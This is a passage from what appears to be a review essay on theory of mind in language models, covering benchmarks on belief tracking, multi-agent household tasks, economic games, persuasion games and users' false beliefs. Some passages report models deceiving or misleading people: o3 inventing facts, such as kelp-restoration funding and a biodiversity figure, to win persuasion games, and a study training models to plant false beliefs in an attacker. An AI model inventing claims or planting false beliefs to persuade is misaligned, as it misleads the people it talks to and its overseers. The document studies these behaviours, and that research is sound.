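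Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, tested how much of the gap such help can close in three small open models. A reminder raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy at predicting what characters would do from 29% to 63%. A worked example from a related story raised it to 66%, but lowered the model's accuracy at judging whether the action was reasonable from 26% to 14%.

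The two studies also report different starting scores for Llama-3.1-8B on the question of reasonableness. Gu and colleagues measured 55%, while Saxena and colleagues measured 26% on the same set of stories. The difference probably comes from how each team worded the prompts and scored the answers, and it is larger than many of the improvements under discussion.

SimpleToM only requires the model to answer questions. Predicting that Mary will pay is an answer to a question about her, so it counts as literal theory of mind under the definitions above. The low scores show that a model can fail to connect two of its own answers, much as GPT-4o did with the boxes and baskets, but they don't show whether the model would fail to warn Mary.

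### EnactToM: a household with private facts

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, May 2026) is a benchmark that tests models by making them act. It credits *How FaR Are Large Language Models From Agents with Theory-of-Mind?* (2023) with showing earlier, in text-based tasks, that models track beliefs but fail to act on them. EnactToM's 300 tasks are set in simulated three-dimensional homes, where two or more agents, usually three, move about, open cupboards and carry objects.

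In one task, three agents have to get a picture frame onto the right cabinet. The first agent knows that the right one is cabinet 43, in the kitchen, but may not enter the kitchen. The second knows that the frame is in a closet but may not enter it. The third has no private information about the frame or the cabinet. Each agent can send very few messages, so the first needs to pass on the cabinet's number before anyone moves the frame.

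Juneja and colleagues automated most of the work of making and running such tasks:

1. A language model writes a goal in a formal planning language, then a general description for all the agents and a few private facts for each. The private facts may include forbidden rooms or the right cabinet, but never whom to tell or when.
2. A program checks the goal, and two other language models judge the quality of the task.
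3. Agents attempt the task with every private fact revealed to all of them. If they still fail, the researchers discard it. Without this check, 51% of the generated tasks were unsolvable even with full information.
4. In the real test, each agent receives only its own facts. It gets twice as many turns and messages as the trial run allowed, to make up for the extra coordination.
5. The agents solve the task if the home ends up in the right physical state. Each agent then answers direct questions about what others know, such as what a partner would report about a certain cabinet.

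The researchers write Kᵢ(φ) for "agent i knows the fact φ". If φ is "the bowl is on the table", K_A(K_B(φ)) means that A knows that B knows the bowl is on the table. They nest these statements up to three levels deep to control how much the agents have to keep track of.

Half of the tasks are purely cooperative. In the rest, each agent also has a private aim, such as leaving the fridge closed when the team wants it open.

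### What went wrong in the household

Seven leading models attempted each task three times. On the harder half of the benchmark, no model solved any task in all three runs, although the models averaged 45% on the direct questions.

The researchers read 40 failed runs and attributed 37 of them (93%) to poor handling of who knew what. In the picture frame run, the first agent spent 15 turns on other jobs before mentioning cabinet 43. By then the second agent had guessed cabinet 40 and the third had put the frame there. In another run, an agent twice asked a partner to put a bowl in a kitchen the partner was not allowed to enter. An agent that could reach only one partner used its message to report that a chest needed closing, and never passed on the number of the table everyone was looking for. Private aims also caused trouble, as when an agent announced that it would close the fridge and then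 closed it.

These are recognisable failures to consider what a partner lacks. But one category, covering 8 of the 40 runs, is harder to interpret. In its example, an agent opened a fridge as required but never told the others. Only the physical state decides whether a task is solved, so that omission couldn't by itself have made the run fail. The audit is better evidence that communication was poor than that poor communication caused 93% of the failures.

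Inferring theory of mind from good teamwork is also risky. *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (2026) reports that language-model agents working together gained mainly from shared information about their partners, and that explicitly predicting their partners' actions did not reliably add to that gain.

### How to read "none in all three runs"

Scores over repeated runs depend heavily on how one combines them. Suppose a model has a 0.4 chance of solving a task, and its runs are independent:

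- The chance that it succeeds in at least one of three runs is 1 − 0.6³ = 0.784, or about 78%.
- The chance that it succeeds in all three is 0.4³ = 0.064, or about 6%.

The same model could do very well or very badly depending on whether one success in three is enough or all three are required. Juneja and colleagues emphasise the all-three score because one success may be luck, which is reasonable for an agent that people must rely on.

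On the hard tasks, though, the models succeeded in only about 5% of single runs. At that rate, three successes in a row would happen about once in 8,000 tries, so the zeros add almost nothing to the low average. The headline also compares an all-three score for acting with a single-run average for answering. The gap is large on either measure, at about 5% for acting and 45% for answering in single runs, and 0% and about 16% when all three runs must succeed.

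It is much less clear on the easier, "standard" half. These are the single-run averages:

| Model | Standard: solved the task | Standard: direct questions | Hard: solved the task | Hard: direct questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |
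| Kimi K2.5* | 5.8% | 5.0% | 5.8% | 44.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini* | 10.8% | 21.7% | 3.3% | 31.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2* | 2.5% | 0.0% | 8.3% | 36.7% |

*Some runs are missing, and the researchers counted them as failures.

Both Gemini models did better at acting than at answering on the standard tasks, and GPT-5.4 did equally well at both. Averaged over all seven models, the two scores are almost identical, at about 19%. Only o3 and GPT-5.4-mini clearly did better at answering than at acting, as expected. If models in general could report beliefs but not use them, this gap should appear across models on these tasks too.

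How the researchers built the hard tasks explains part of the contrast. They gave the generating model example tasks, and GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet or DeepSeek had failed 90% of the examples for the hard set, compared with 80% for the standard set. The filter also normally kept a new task only if a target model failed it when the facts were private. The low scores for acting therefore partly result from how the tasks were selected, as with the stories that Sclar and colleagues designed to make GPT-4o fail. No Gemini model supplied any of the failed examples, which may have helped the Gemini models on the standard set, but they also did badly on the hard one.

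Every model answered more of the direct questions correctly on the hard set than on the standard set. The tasks were not selected for the difficulty of these questions, which were probably easier in the hard set. The higher scores on them also widened the gap.

The questions are an imperfect measure of what an agent knew while it was acting. The agents answer them at the end, when a late message may already have told them what they needed earlier. Answers must also give the right terms in the right order, so some may be marked wrong because of their format. Each half of the benchmark has 150 tasks, but the steps between the reported percentages suggest that each score is based on about 40, so chance could have a large effect on the results. Juneja and colleagues give no scores for people, who might also struggle if they could send only one message and couldn't enter the kitchen.

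### Economic games

Two-player games are another way to test whether a model acts on what others know, and language models have done much better at them. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, published by Aamir Sohail and colleagues in August 2026, reports results from 251 human participants and 2,099 runs of GPT-5, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek.

In the inspection game, the participant plays an employee. In each of 150 rounds, the employee chooses whether to work or shirk, and the employer simultaneously chooses whether to inspect. The employee does best by working when the employer inspects and shirking when it doesn't. The employer is a computer program that tracks the employee's choices and accounts for what the employee would expect it to do, so an employee who falls into a habit soon does worse.

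The other game was rock-paper-scissors against three programs that reasoned at different depths. The first followed past choices without accounting for its opponent's thinking. The second anticipated a player like the first, and the third anticipated a player like the second. People played 40 rounds against each program, but each model run faced only one. The researchers called the moves J, Q and Z because models tend to favour some of the usual names.

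### Estimating depth of reasoning from choices

A payoff alone doesn't reveal how a player chose. Sohail and colleagues therefore wrote down several possible strategies as equations and checked which best predicted each group's choices. For the inspection game, the main ones were:

- **Reinforcement learning:** repeat whatever has paid off, and ignore the employer's thinking.
- **Fictitious play:** estimate from past rounds how likely the employer is to inspect, and choose accordingly.
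- **Influence play:** do the same, but also allow for how one's own last choice will change what the employer expects.

Let P be the employee's estimate of the chance that the employer will not inspect. Influence play updates it after each round like this:

new P = P + η(p − P) + κ(q − Q)

Here p is 1 if the employer did not inspect and 0 if it did. q is 1 if the employee worked and 0 if not, and Q is the employee's estimate of the probability the employer gave to the employee working. The numbers η and κ set how strongly the employee reacts to each surprise. With κ = 0, the formula becomes fictitious play.

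Suppose P = 0.5, Q = 0.2, η = 0.3 and κ = 0.1. The employee works and the employer doesn't inspect. The new estimate is 0.5 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.5) + 0.1 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.73. The first addition reflects what the employer just did. The second reflects the employee's belief about the employer's beliefs, which is that an employer who has seen the employee work will expect more work, and so will be less likely to inspect.

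The researchers fitted η and κ to the recorded choices and compared how well each strategy predicted choices it had not been fitted to. They then ran the strategy that predicted best as a simulated player to see whether it behaved like the original player.

Influence play best fitted how people played, and also how GPT-5 played without any special prompt. GPT-5 earned 26.6 points per round, not significantly different from the human average of about 27. The simulated player using influence play matched GPT-5's payoff and how often it worked, but it switched between working and shirking in 43% of rounds, compared with 53% for GPT-5. Influence play therefore only partly explains GPT-5's behaviour.

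In rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 earned more than people against all three programs. It was the only player whose results improved as the opponent reasoned more deeply. People did slightly worse against deeper opponents, and DeepSeek did much worse. Round-by-round estimates of each player's reasoning depth suggested that GPT-5 usually reasoned one step deeper than its opponent, which is the right strategy. People did this reliably only against the simplest program.

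Those estimates exclude the 45% of rounds in which no single depth was clearly the most likely. Within each group, players who matched the right depth more often did not score significantly higher. The comparison with people was also uneven, because models saw a list of the last ten rounds and had unlimited time, while people had to remember what had happened and choose within three or four seconds. The many GPT-5 runs are repetitions of one model under one prompt, not a varied sample like the human participants.

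### Better payoffs with worse predictions

Sohail and colleagues also tried asking the models that don't reason by default to predict the employer's choice before making their own. All three earned more in the inspection game:

| Model | Payoff without predicting | Payoff when predicting first | Accuracy of the predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 | above chance |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 | at chance |
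| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 | below chance |

GPT-4.1 came to perform as well as people, and its choices changed from resembling reinforcement learning to resembling influence play. We would expect this if the prompt had made it consider its opponent. But Gemini's payoff rose by more than half even though its predictions were less accurate than a coin toss.

Predicting first probably helped by making the models less predictable, which it could do even when the predictions were poor. With the ordinary prompt, DeepSeek worked in only 1.4% of rounds, so an employer that learns could easily exploit it. When it had to predict first, it worked in 40% of rounds and switched often. Groups that switched more also tended to earn more.

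Influence play also best fit Gemini's choices when it predicted first, even though its predictions were poor. A strategy that involves beliefs about beliefs can therefore describe a player's choices well even if the player is bad at predicting its opponent's moves. Against the partner that always made the same move, Llama-2 predicted almost perfectly but played almost at random. Researchers need to record predictions and payoffs separately, and to check what a player that merely varied its moves would have earned.

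### Why the household and the games give different results

A general inability to turn beliefs into action can't easily explain the household failures, because GPT-5 did well in both games. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, by Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, reports that GPT-5 also beat people at making characters believe something by moving objects and directing others. The failures aren't limited to older models, since GPT-5.4 solved hardly any of the hard household tasks.

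In the games, a player faces one opponent, has two or three possible moves, and is told after every round what the opponent did and how the round was scored. A player that misjudges its opponent can find out within seconds and has dozens of rounds to adjust. In the household task, by contrast, an agent must work out that a partner is missing information from facts such as who can enter which room. It then has to choose whom to tell before the partner acts, and it may not learn that it chose badly until the frame is on the wrong cabinet. One agent's mistake can also spoil the whole team's work.

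The choice of tasks matters too. Sohail and colleagues used two games from psychology experiments with people, whereas Juneja and colleagues searched for tasks that models fail. To find out how much each difference contributes, researchers could run one model in both settings and change one feature at a time. For example, they might hide the employer's choices in the inspection game, or let household agents repeat a task after learning what their partners had not known.

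The situation of the agent with the skipped test is more like the household than the games. The agent knows something the engineer doesn't, it may get only one report in which to mention it, and nobody tells it afterwards what she believed.

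## Testing whether a model can plan to change what someone believes

An agent that tells the engineer about the skipped test is trying to change what she believes. To do this well, it needs to know that she is mistaken and work out which message would correct her. Researchers call this ability planning theory of mind, which means using a causal model of someone's mind to choose actions that will change what they believe or do.

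### Predicting a mind and changing one

Ho, Saxe and Cushman (2022), in *Planning with Theory of Mind*, point out that psychologists have mostly studied theory of mind as a way of predicting what people will do. In their example, Harold wants lunch from a Lebanese food truck and wrongly believes it is in the north lot. His friend Grace knows it has moved to the south lot. She can use a simple rule, such as "Harold goes to the last place he saw the truck", to predict where he will go, and she could have learned that rule just by watching him.

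She can't work out from the rule how to get him to the south lot. Suppose she has also noticed that Harold uses the south door only when the truck is in the south lot. When he uses that door, it is a very good sign that he will go there. But if she urged him to take the south door today, he would walk out and turn north, because his belief would not have changed. If she understands that he goes north because of that belief, she will try to change it, perhaps by telling him to look out of the south window.

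*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of understanding *causal* theory of mind. It calls a learned link between cues and behaviour *associative* theory of mind. Grace's rule about the last place Harold saw the truck could be purely associative and still be enough to pass a false-belief test.

People can also influence each other by habit. If Harold smiles whenever Grace uses a certain phrase, she may start using it more often without considering why he smiles. Ho and colleagues think that habits like this account for much of everyday social life, and that people plan with theory of mind mainly when a situation is new. So a test of planning has to be one that a model can't pass by repeating familiar moves.

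### The rules of MindGames

*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) introduces a persuasion game called MindGames to test this. A persuader and a listener discuss three proposals on a subject such as AI policy. Each proposal raises, lowers or has no effect on each of three attributes, such as the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine of these facts, but the listener doesn't know four of them. The persuader has eight messages to get the listener to choose a particular proposal.

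The listener initially prefers one of the other two proposals, and if it learned all the facts it would prefer the remaining one. To win, the persuader has to reveal two of the four missing facts and withhold the other two.

In one game that follows these rules, the persuader wants the listener to choose A. The listener likes safety, dislikes fast development and doesn't care about public trust. An effect the listener likes counts as +1 and one it dislikes counts as −1.

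| Proposal | Safety | Development | Public trust | Total at the start | After two facts | After all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no effect: 0 | slower: +1 (missing) | higher: 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | higher: +1 (missing) | slower: +1 (missing) | lower: 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C | lower: −1 (missing) | slower: +1 | no effect: 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The listener starts out preferring C. If the persuader says that A slows development and that C lowers safety, the listener switches to A. If the persuader also explains what B does, the listener switches to B. The right facts to share depend on the listener's values as well as its knowledge. A listener who liked fast development would see slower development as a reason against A.

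In one condition, the persuader can see what the listener knows and values. In the other, the persuader has to find this out by asking questions such as "What do you know about the proposals?" and "Which of these do you like?"

The original listener is a program called a rational bot. It answers questions truthfully, volunteers nothing, believes whatever it hears and picks the proposal with the highest total. If two proposals tie, it keeps the one it preferred first. GPT-4o identifies the facts and questions in each message, but the bot chooses by a fixed rule, so charm and rhetoric have no effect.

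A persuader who revealed facts at random would win much less than a third of the time. Of the nine facts, two help, two do harm and five are ones the listener already has. If the persuader picks n facts at random, with repeats allowed, the chance of winning is

P(win) = (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first factor is the chance of never picking a harmful fact. The second is the chance of picking both helpful facts, given that no harmful one was picked. The result peaks at about 7.5% when n = 6.

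### o1-preview and o3 against the bot

The 2025 study compared several models with 124 people. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview won 78% of its games when it could see the listener's mind, while people won only 22%. When the listener's mind was hidden, people won 29%. o1-preview did not do significantly better than 10%, the researchers' generous allowance for chance. (The paper is inconsistent about its exact score, with figures that imply anything from 10% to 20%.)

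People also played the hidden games differently from the models. They asked about everything the bot knew and valued in about 40% of games, whereas no model did so in more than 23%. o1-preview revealed an average of 2.3 facts in its opening message, compared with 0.5 for people. People's win rate rose from zero to 29% by the end of the eighth message, but the models did about as well with one message as with eight.

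The 2026 study tested o3, a later reasoning model from OpenAI, and reused the earlier results from humans playing against the bot. It also added two experiments in which people replaced the bot as listeners. In one, they played a role in which the researchers told them what to like and dislike, and paid them a bonus for choosing the best proposal by those values. In the other, they filled in a survey about their own preferences and then chose for themselves. The last two columns give averages per game.

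| Listener | Persuader | Won, mind shown | Won, mind hidden | Questions asked, mind hidden | Facts revealed, mind hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | o3 | 65% | 6% | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Rational bot | People | 22% | 29% | 6.1 | 2.5 |
| Person playing a role | o3 | 66% | 51% | 0.4 | 4.4 |
| Person playing a role | People | 35% | 34% | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Person with own values | o3 | 94% | 43% | 0.6 | 5.1 |
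| Person with own values | People | 54% | 37% | 1.3 | 2.6 |

By the formula above, revealing five or six facts at random would win about 7% of games, so o3 did no better than chance against the bot when the bot's mind was hidden. Revealing two or three at random would win between 2% and 5%. People revealed about that many and won 29%, so at least some of them must have chosen their facts well.

In one of the games that o3 lost, it opened by praising a proposal because it would speed up development and raise public trust, and revealed four facts in doing so. The listener disliked both effects, but o3 didn't ask whether the listener wanted them until its fourth message.

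### Why people were easier to persuade

When people replaced the bot as listeners, o3's success in the hidden condition rose from 6% to 51%, although it asked only about two questions in every five games. Its lead over human persuaders in that condition was small enough to be due to chance in both experiments. When o3 was shown the listener's mental state, its lead was larger and less likely to be due to chance.

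o3 had not become better at finding the right two facts. Moore and colleagues worked out what the bot would have chosen after each role-play conversation. In the hidden condition, what o3 revealed would have persuaded the bot only 2% of the time, and the same was true of the human persuaders.

One reason is that people are more obliging. In the game above, a listener who learns only that A slows development will value A and C equally. The bot stays with C, but a person might agree to A because the persuader wants it. The role-playing listeners almost never chose worse for themselves than the bot would have, and in 19% of games they chose better, so they weren't simply gullible. People also volunteer what they know and want, so a persuader doesn't always have to ask.

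o3 also said things that the bot would have ignored. The game specified only whether a proposal would raise or lower an attribute, but o3 added details of its own. It told one listener that 2% of an ocean energy project's revenue would pay for restoring kelp beds and coral, and told another that reefs around the turbines would raise local biodiversity by at least 20%. Both listeners chose its proposal.

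Moore and colleagues suggest that o3 may have learned in training that giving a lot of information tends to succeed, which would be a habit in Ho's sense. But their statistics offer little support for the idea that giving more information helped. Once they accounted for whether the persuader was o3 or a person, the number of facts revealed did not predict success in either experiment with human listeners. In the role-play experiment, longer messages were associated with less success.

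The experiments with people were also small, partly because the researchers excluded so many games. They kept 184 of 413 role-play games, dropping 47 unfinished games and 182 in which the listener's choice before the conversation didn't fit the assigned values. So in about half of the finished games, the listener had misapplied those values before the persuader wrote anything. In the experiment with people's own values, the researchers kept 146 of 422 games, and o3's score of 94% comes from just 18 of them. The exclusions don't seem to explain o3's success, however. When the researchers restored the games with mismatched first choices, o3's lead in that experiment became statistically significant even in the hidden condition.

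### Does o3 lack a causal picture of minds?

Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 shows no evidence of planning theory of mind, and that its understanding of people may be associative. They acknowledge that its failure against the bot could have other causes. o3 might be bad at planning over several steps or at keeping track of who knows what. It might also be poorly suited to a listener that never volunteers anything, because most of the conversations in its training text were more cooperative. GPT-4o's labelling also added some noise. A human rater who checked 74 messages found 34 that revealed a fact, 8 of which GPT-4o had missed.

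A persuader has to find out what the listener knows and wants, then work out which facts would change the listener's choice. o3 was much better than people at the second task, succeeding 65% of the time when it was shown what the bot knew and wanted. Moore and colleagues think it could do this with the simple heuristic that listeners choose whatever best satisfies their preferences. But using that heuristic to predict how a new fact will change a choice already means combining beliefs with desires, much as a causal model would.

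Variants of the game in the 2025 study also suggest that o1-preview's main difficulty was finding out what the listener knew and valued. When this information was hidden, o1-preview won 60% of games after seeing an example of a well-played one, and 80% when it had to choose its moves from a fixed menu that included asking for the information. A written hint that it could ask questions didn't help. These figures come from only 20 games each, but they suggest that o1-preview could use the answers once it had asked. The models without built-in reasoning had a different problem, because the variants made them ask more questions but didn't help them win more games.

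Failing to ask what a listener wants is still a weakness in theory of mind, because a persuader who understands that listeners want different things has a good reason to ask. But this failure is narrower than lacking any causal model of minds.

The human results don't fit the causal account neatly either. If people were using a causal model of the listener, being shown its mental states should have helped them, but they won slightly less often when they were shown them. The difference may be due to chance, and individual results ranged from winning every game to winning none. Moore and colleagues suspect that many participants had trouble with the instructions.

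### Changing beliefs without conversation

In June 2026, Slater and colleagues tested whether models could give characters particular beliefs by controlling what they saw. One goal was for Olivia to be in the cafeteria, believing that a laptop was in the break room when it was in reception. The solution is to bring Olivia and the laptop to the break room, send her to the cafeteria, and then move the laptop to reception. This is the Sally-Anne story, except that the model has to create the false belief instead of answering a question about it.

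The researchers ran 600 tasks, 440 of which involved false beliefs. They also tested whether the models could answer questions about stories in which the same goals had already been achieved. These are the scores on the false-belief tasks:

| | Achieved the goal by acting | Answered every question correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80% | 77% |
| People | 55% | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48% | 81% |
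| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34% | 84% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | under 1% | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 7% |

Four of the models did about equally well on the questions, but GPT-5 was far better than the others at acting. The comparison with people is less exact because the 40 participants had passed two practice tasks and moved the characters by dragging them around a screen, while the models worked in text. GPT-5 did no better than people at inducing true beliefs, and its results varied more across settings, such as a hotel or a military base.

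The characters in these tasks go wherever the model sends them and know only what it lets them see. The model doesn't need to ask them anything, so the test resembles the version of MindGames in which the model is shown the listener's mental state. GPT-5's score is further evidence that a model can plan how to change someone's beliefs when it already knows what they believe.

### Newer models and hidden knowledge

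Nobody appears to have published MindGames results for a model newer than o3. The nearest test is in *Playing Along* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2026), which studied models defending private information. In one scenario, an AI attacker wants to know which department and team an employee called Diana works in. The defender doesn't know that the attacker already knows she is in the Operations division. The defender has to convince the attacker of a wrong answer. If the defender names a department outside Operations, the attacker will notice the contradiction and trust it less.

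When the attacker had prior knowledge like this, Gemini 3 Pro succeeded in 34% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 27%, even though the prompt told them to reason about the attacker's beliefs. Gemini's estimate of what the attacker already knew was correct less than half the time. Newer models evidently still have trouble finding out what someone knows, at least when that person is trying to catch them out.

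Xiao and colleagues also trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, on the task. When they rewarded it only for correctly identifying the attacker's prior knowledge, and not for deception, its success at fooling the attacker rose from 13% to 41%. This is good evidence that learning to model the listener can make a system more persuasive.

### Persuasion with and without a picture of the listener

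The attacker could check the defender's claims against what it knew, but the people in MindGames were judging invented proposals and had little they could use to check o3's claims. An accurate picture of the listener may matter most when the listener can catch mistakes or isn't persuaded by general arguments. Moore and colleagues similarly expect people to have an advantage over models like o3 when listeners think carefully about each argument, but they haven't tested this.

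Outside such games, researchers have studied whether models persuade better when given information about the listener. The findings conflict, as *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) notes. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites a study in which GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it had demographic information about its opponent. It also cites large studies in which such tailoring added little to a strong general prompt. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), personalisation increased persuasion by an average of only 0.43 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). The more persuasive strategies in that study tended to include more factual claims, but this correlation doesn't prove that the claims caused the persuasion.

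A model given information about someone may not use it to work out what they believe. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that persuasion studies almost exclusively report outcomes, such as changes in attitude, without measuring the psychological processes behind them. Some developers add components that model the listener. *ToMAP* (2025), for example, gives a persuader one component that anticipates counterarguments and another that predicts the listener's attitude.

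A system can persuade people without an accurate picture of their minds, although such a picture can help. o3 persuaded about half of the role-playing listeners while rarely asking what they knew or wanted. Success at persuasion is therefore weak evidence of theory of mind. An overseer also can't assume that a model is unable to mislead people just because it fails a test of planning theory of mind.

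## Checking whether a model tracks what its user believes and knows

These tests mostly cover the beliefs of characters in stories, simulated partners or opponents in a game. In an ordinary conversation, a model has to track what its user believes and knows without being told what the user has seen and missed.

Suppose the engineer writes to her agent, "I think all the tests ran. Can we release?" The agent needs to recognize that she believes this, even though one test was skipped. It also needs to estimate what else she knows, such as what the skipped test was for, to judge how much to explain. Its answer should differ from the one it would give a colleague who already knew about the skipped test. A model could do any one of these things without the others, so each needs to be tested separately.

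### When the user believes something false

Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, introduced KaBLE (Knowledge and Belief Evaluation), a set of 13,000 questions in 13 tasks. Some tasks ask whether a statement is true, and others ask whether somebody believes it. A false statement needs different answers to these questions:

| The model reads | Question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
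| "I believe that people use only 10% of their brains." | Is it true that they do? | No |
| "I believe that people use only 10% of their brains." | Do I believe that they do? | Yes |
| "Mary believes that people use only 10% of their brains." | Does Mary believe that they do? | Yes |

The models confirmed that the user held a belief in 92.1% of cases where the belief was true, but in only 54.4% of cases where it was false. They did much better when the false belief was someone else's, at 80.7%.

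The published version of the study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025 and covered 24 models. Nature Asia's press release, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), compares models released before GPT-4o (May 2024) with GPT-4o and later models. The older models were 38.6% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one, and the newer models were 34.3% less likely. For beliefs held by a third person, the drop was 15.5% in the older models and 1.6% in the newer ones.

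The newer models had almost stopped making this mistake about Mary, so they could evidently represent a false belief. But they still made the mistake about the user. A high score on Sally-Anne stories, which are all about third parties, therefore doesn't show that a model will recognise a user's false belief.

The example about brains comes from Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025), an interview with James Zou, who led the study with Mirac Suzgun. Zou describes telling ChatGPT that he believes people use only 10% of their brains, then asking what fraction he believes they use. ChatGPT asks for clarification and explains that the figure is a myth, but doesn't acknowledge that he believes it.

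A good reply would acknowledge the user's belief and then correct it: "You told me 10%. That's a common myth, though, and people actually use nearly all of the brain." Acknowledging the belief first makes clear which assumption the reply is correcting. In some settings, the belief itself matters. For example, a psychiatrist who asks an assistant to summarise a patient's beliefs needs the summary to include the false ones.

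A reply like this can't earn credit on KaBLE, because the model has to choose between "yes", "no" and "undeterminable". The right answer to "Do I believe that?" is also always "yes", so a model that agreed with everything would get full marks on that task. A stricter test would ask, for each false statement, whether the user believes it and whether it is true, and would count a success only if the model answers both correctly.

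### Checking the fact instead of the belief

Models sometimes deny that a user believes something the user has just said they believe. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, argue that this happens because models asked whether the user believes a claim instead answer whether the claim is true.

Nguyen and Salim gave the KaBLE question to ten open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3.5 families, using 18 phrasings. With "I believe", accuracy was 28 percentage points lower for false claims than for true ones. The gap was 50 points with "I vaguely remember" and 49 with "I am certain". With "I seriously doubt", the models instead did 14 points better on false claims. This fits the explanation, since a model that checks a false claim will find that the user is right to doubt it.

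They then had another language model sort samples of the written reasoning. In about 43% of the sample, the model had mainly checked the fact. When the claim was false, those answers were right only 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the others. Something about the prompts could have caused both the checking and the errors, so Nguyen and Salim also added instructions about checking. The table gives the models' average accuracy on false claims:

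| The user's wording | No instruction | Must check facts | May check facts | Must not check facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "believe", "think", "suppose", "am certain" | 48.3% | 37.2% | 56.8% | 80.7% |
| "vaguely remember" | 33.4% | 25.0% | 39.3% | 62.0% |
| "am 80% confident" | 57.0% | 36.0% | 59.1% | 81.5% |
| "seriously doubt" | 69.1% | 61.2% | 72.0% | 80.6% |

Adding one sentence corrected much of the failure. This is good evidence that the models usually had the information but were answering the wrong question. Even telling them they could check facts helped a little, perhaps because it made clearer that the question was about something else.

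A developer couldn't simply put this instruction into a chatbot, though, because it could also stop the model from correcting people who need correcting, as Nguyen and Salim warn. They tried a more selective method, reducing the model's internal attention to the claim while it answered. In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised accuracy at confirming false beliefs from 59% to 71%, while accuracy at judging the same claims fell only from 83% to 80%. The method did little for the other nine models. Nguyen and Salim didn't test the leading closed models, or conversations longer than one message.

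### Estimating what someone doesn't know

The curse of knowledge, which leads young children to say that Sally will look in the box, can also distort adults' estimates of what others know. In one experiment, participants read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas. Those who learned that it had ended in a stalemate thought that uninformed people would be more likely to predict one. Psychologists think the bias arises partly because people fail to set aside their own knowledge, and partly because they assume that what comes easily to mind is widely known. An expert with this bias will leave out steps that a beginner needs.

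In 2007 Susan Birch and Paul Bloom measured the bias in adults, who rarely fail the ordinary Sally-Anne test. In their story, a girl puts her violin in a blue container and leaves. Her sister moves the violin to another of the four containers and then rearranges them all. Participants estimated the chance that the girl would look first in each container. Knowing where the violin really was raised their estimate for that container by 11 percentage points. The estimate rose by a further 15 points if that container now stood where the blue one had been, which gave the girl a plausible reason to look there.

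Nutchanon Yongsatianchot repeated the experiment with language models in *The Curse of Knowledge in Language Models*, published in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2026*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues. The 1,350 trials covered GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning effort. GPT-5 gave the blue container a probability of about 100% in every condition, so it showed no curse of knowledge. GPT-4o-mini gave it 12% to 35%, and mostly estimated where the violin could be instead of where the girl would think it was.

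GPT-4o gave the blue container 43% when the prompt didn't say where the violin had gone, and about 77% when it did. Telling GPT-4o the true location made it more accurate about the girl's belief, which is the opposite of the human bias. Its remaining errors in those conditions came from predicting that she would return to the same spot in the room, whichever container stood there.

A model can be free of a human bias and still mispredict how people will answer. When Yongsatianchot asked GPT-5 to predict people's answers, it expected them to give the blue container a probability of 80% to 85%, but people had given it 59% to 71%. GPT-5 often cited studies in which 80% to 90% of people choose the original container, but those studies mostly used two containers, not four. The story also states exactly what the girl missed, whereas a model explaining something to a user has to work out what the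 user doesn't know.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, showed 21 models questions from a medical licensing exam, an English reading test and the American SAT, along with the correct answers, and asked how hard each question was. They used a rank correlation to compare the models' ratings with difficulty measured on real students. A correlation of 1 means that a model ranked the questions in the same order of difficulty as the students' results, and 0 means that the two orders were unrelated.

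The average was 0.28. GPT-4.1 did best at 0.44, while GPT-5 was better at answering the questions but reached only 0.34. The more advanced models generally rated the questions as too easy. Their ratings were also closer to each other than to the students' results, so asking a second model may only repeat the first one's mistake.

Telling a model to imagine being a weak student barely changed how well it did. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 92.4% to 91.4% on the SAT maths questions and from 94.6% to 93.9% on the medical questions. For 70% of the medical questions that students found hardest, over 90% of the models answered correctly. Li and colleagues call this a curse of knowledge, because the models couldn't set aside what they knew.

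Birch and Bloom measured a different failure, which GPT-5 did not show. It could ignore the violin's true location when predicting what the girl would do, but it couldn't convincingly act out not understanding algebra. A good tutor doesn't need to act out a student's ignorance as long as she can predict where the student will go wrong. The correlations are better evidence of whether a model can make such predictions, and they are low. But Li and colleagues give no estimates by teachers for comparison, and they measured difficulty for a whole population of students, while a model in conversation can learn about one particular student from what she writes.

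### The model's internal estimate of its user

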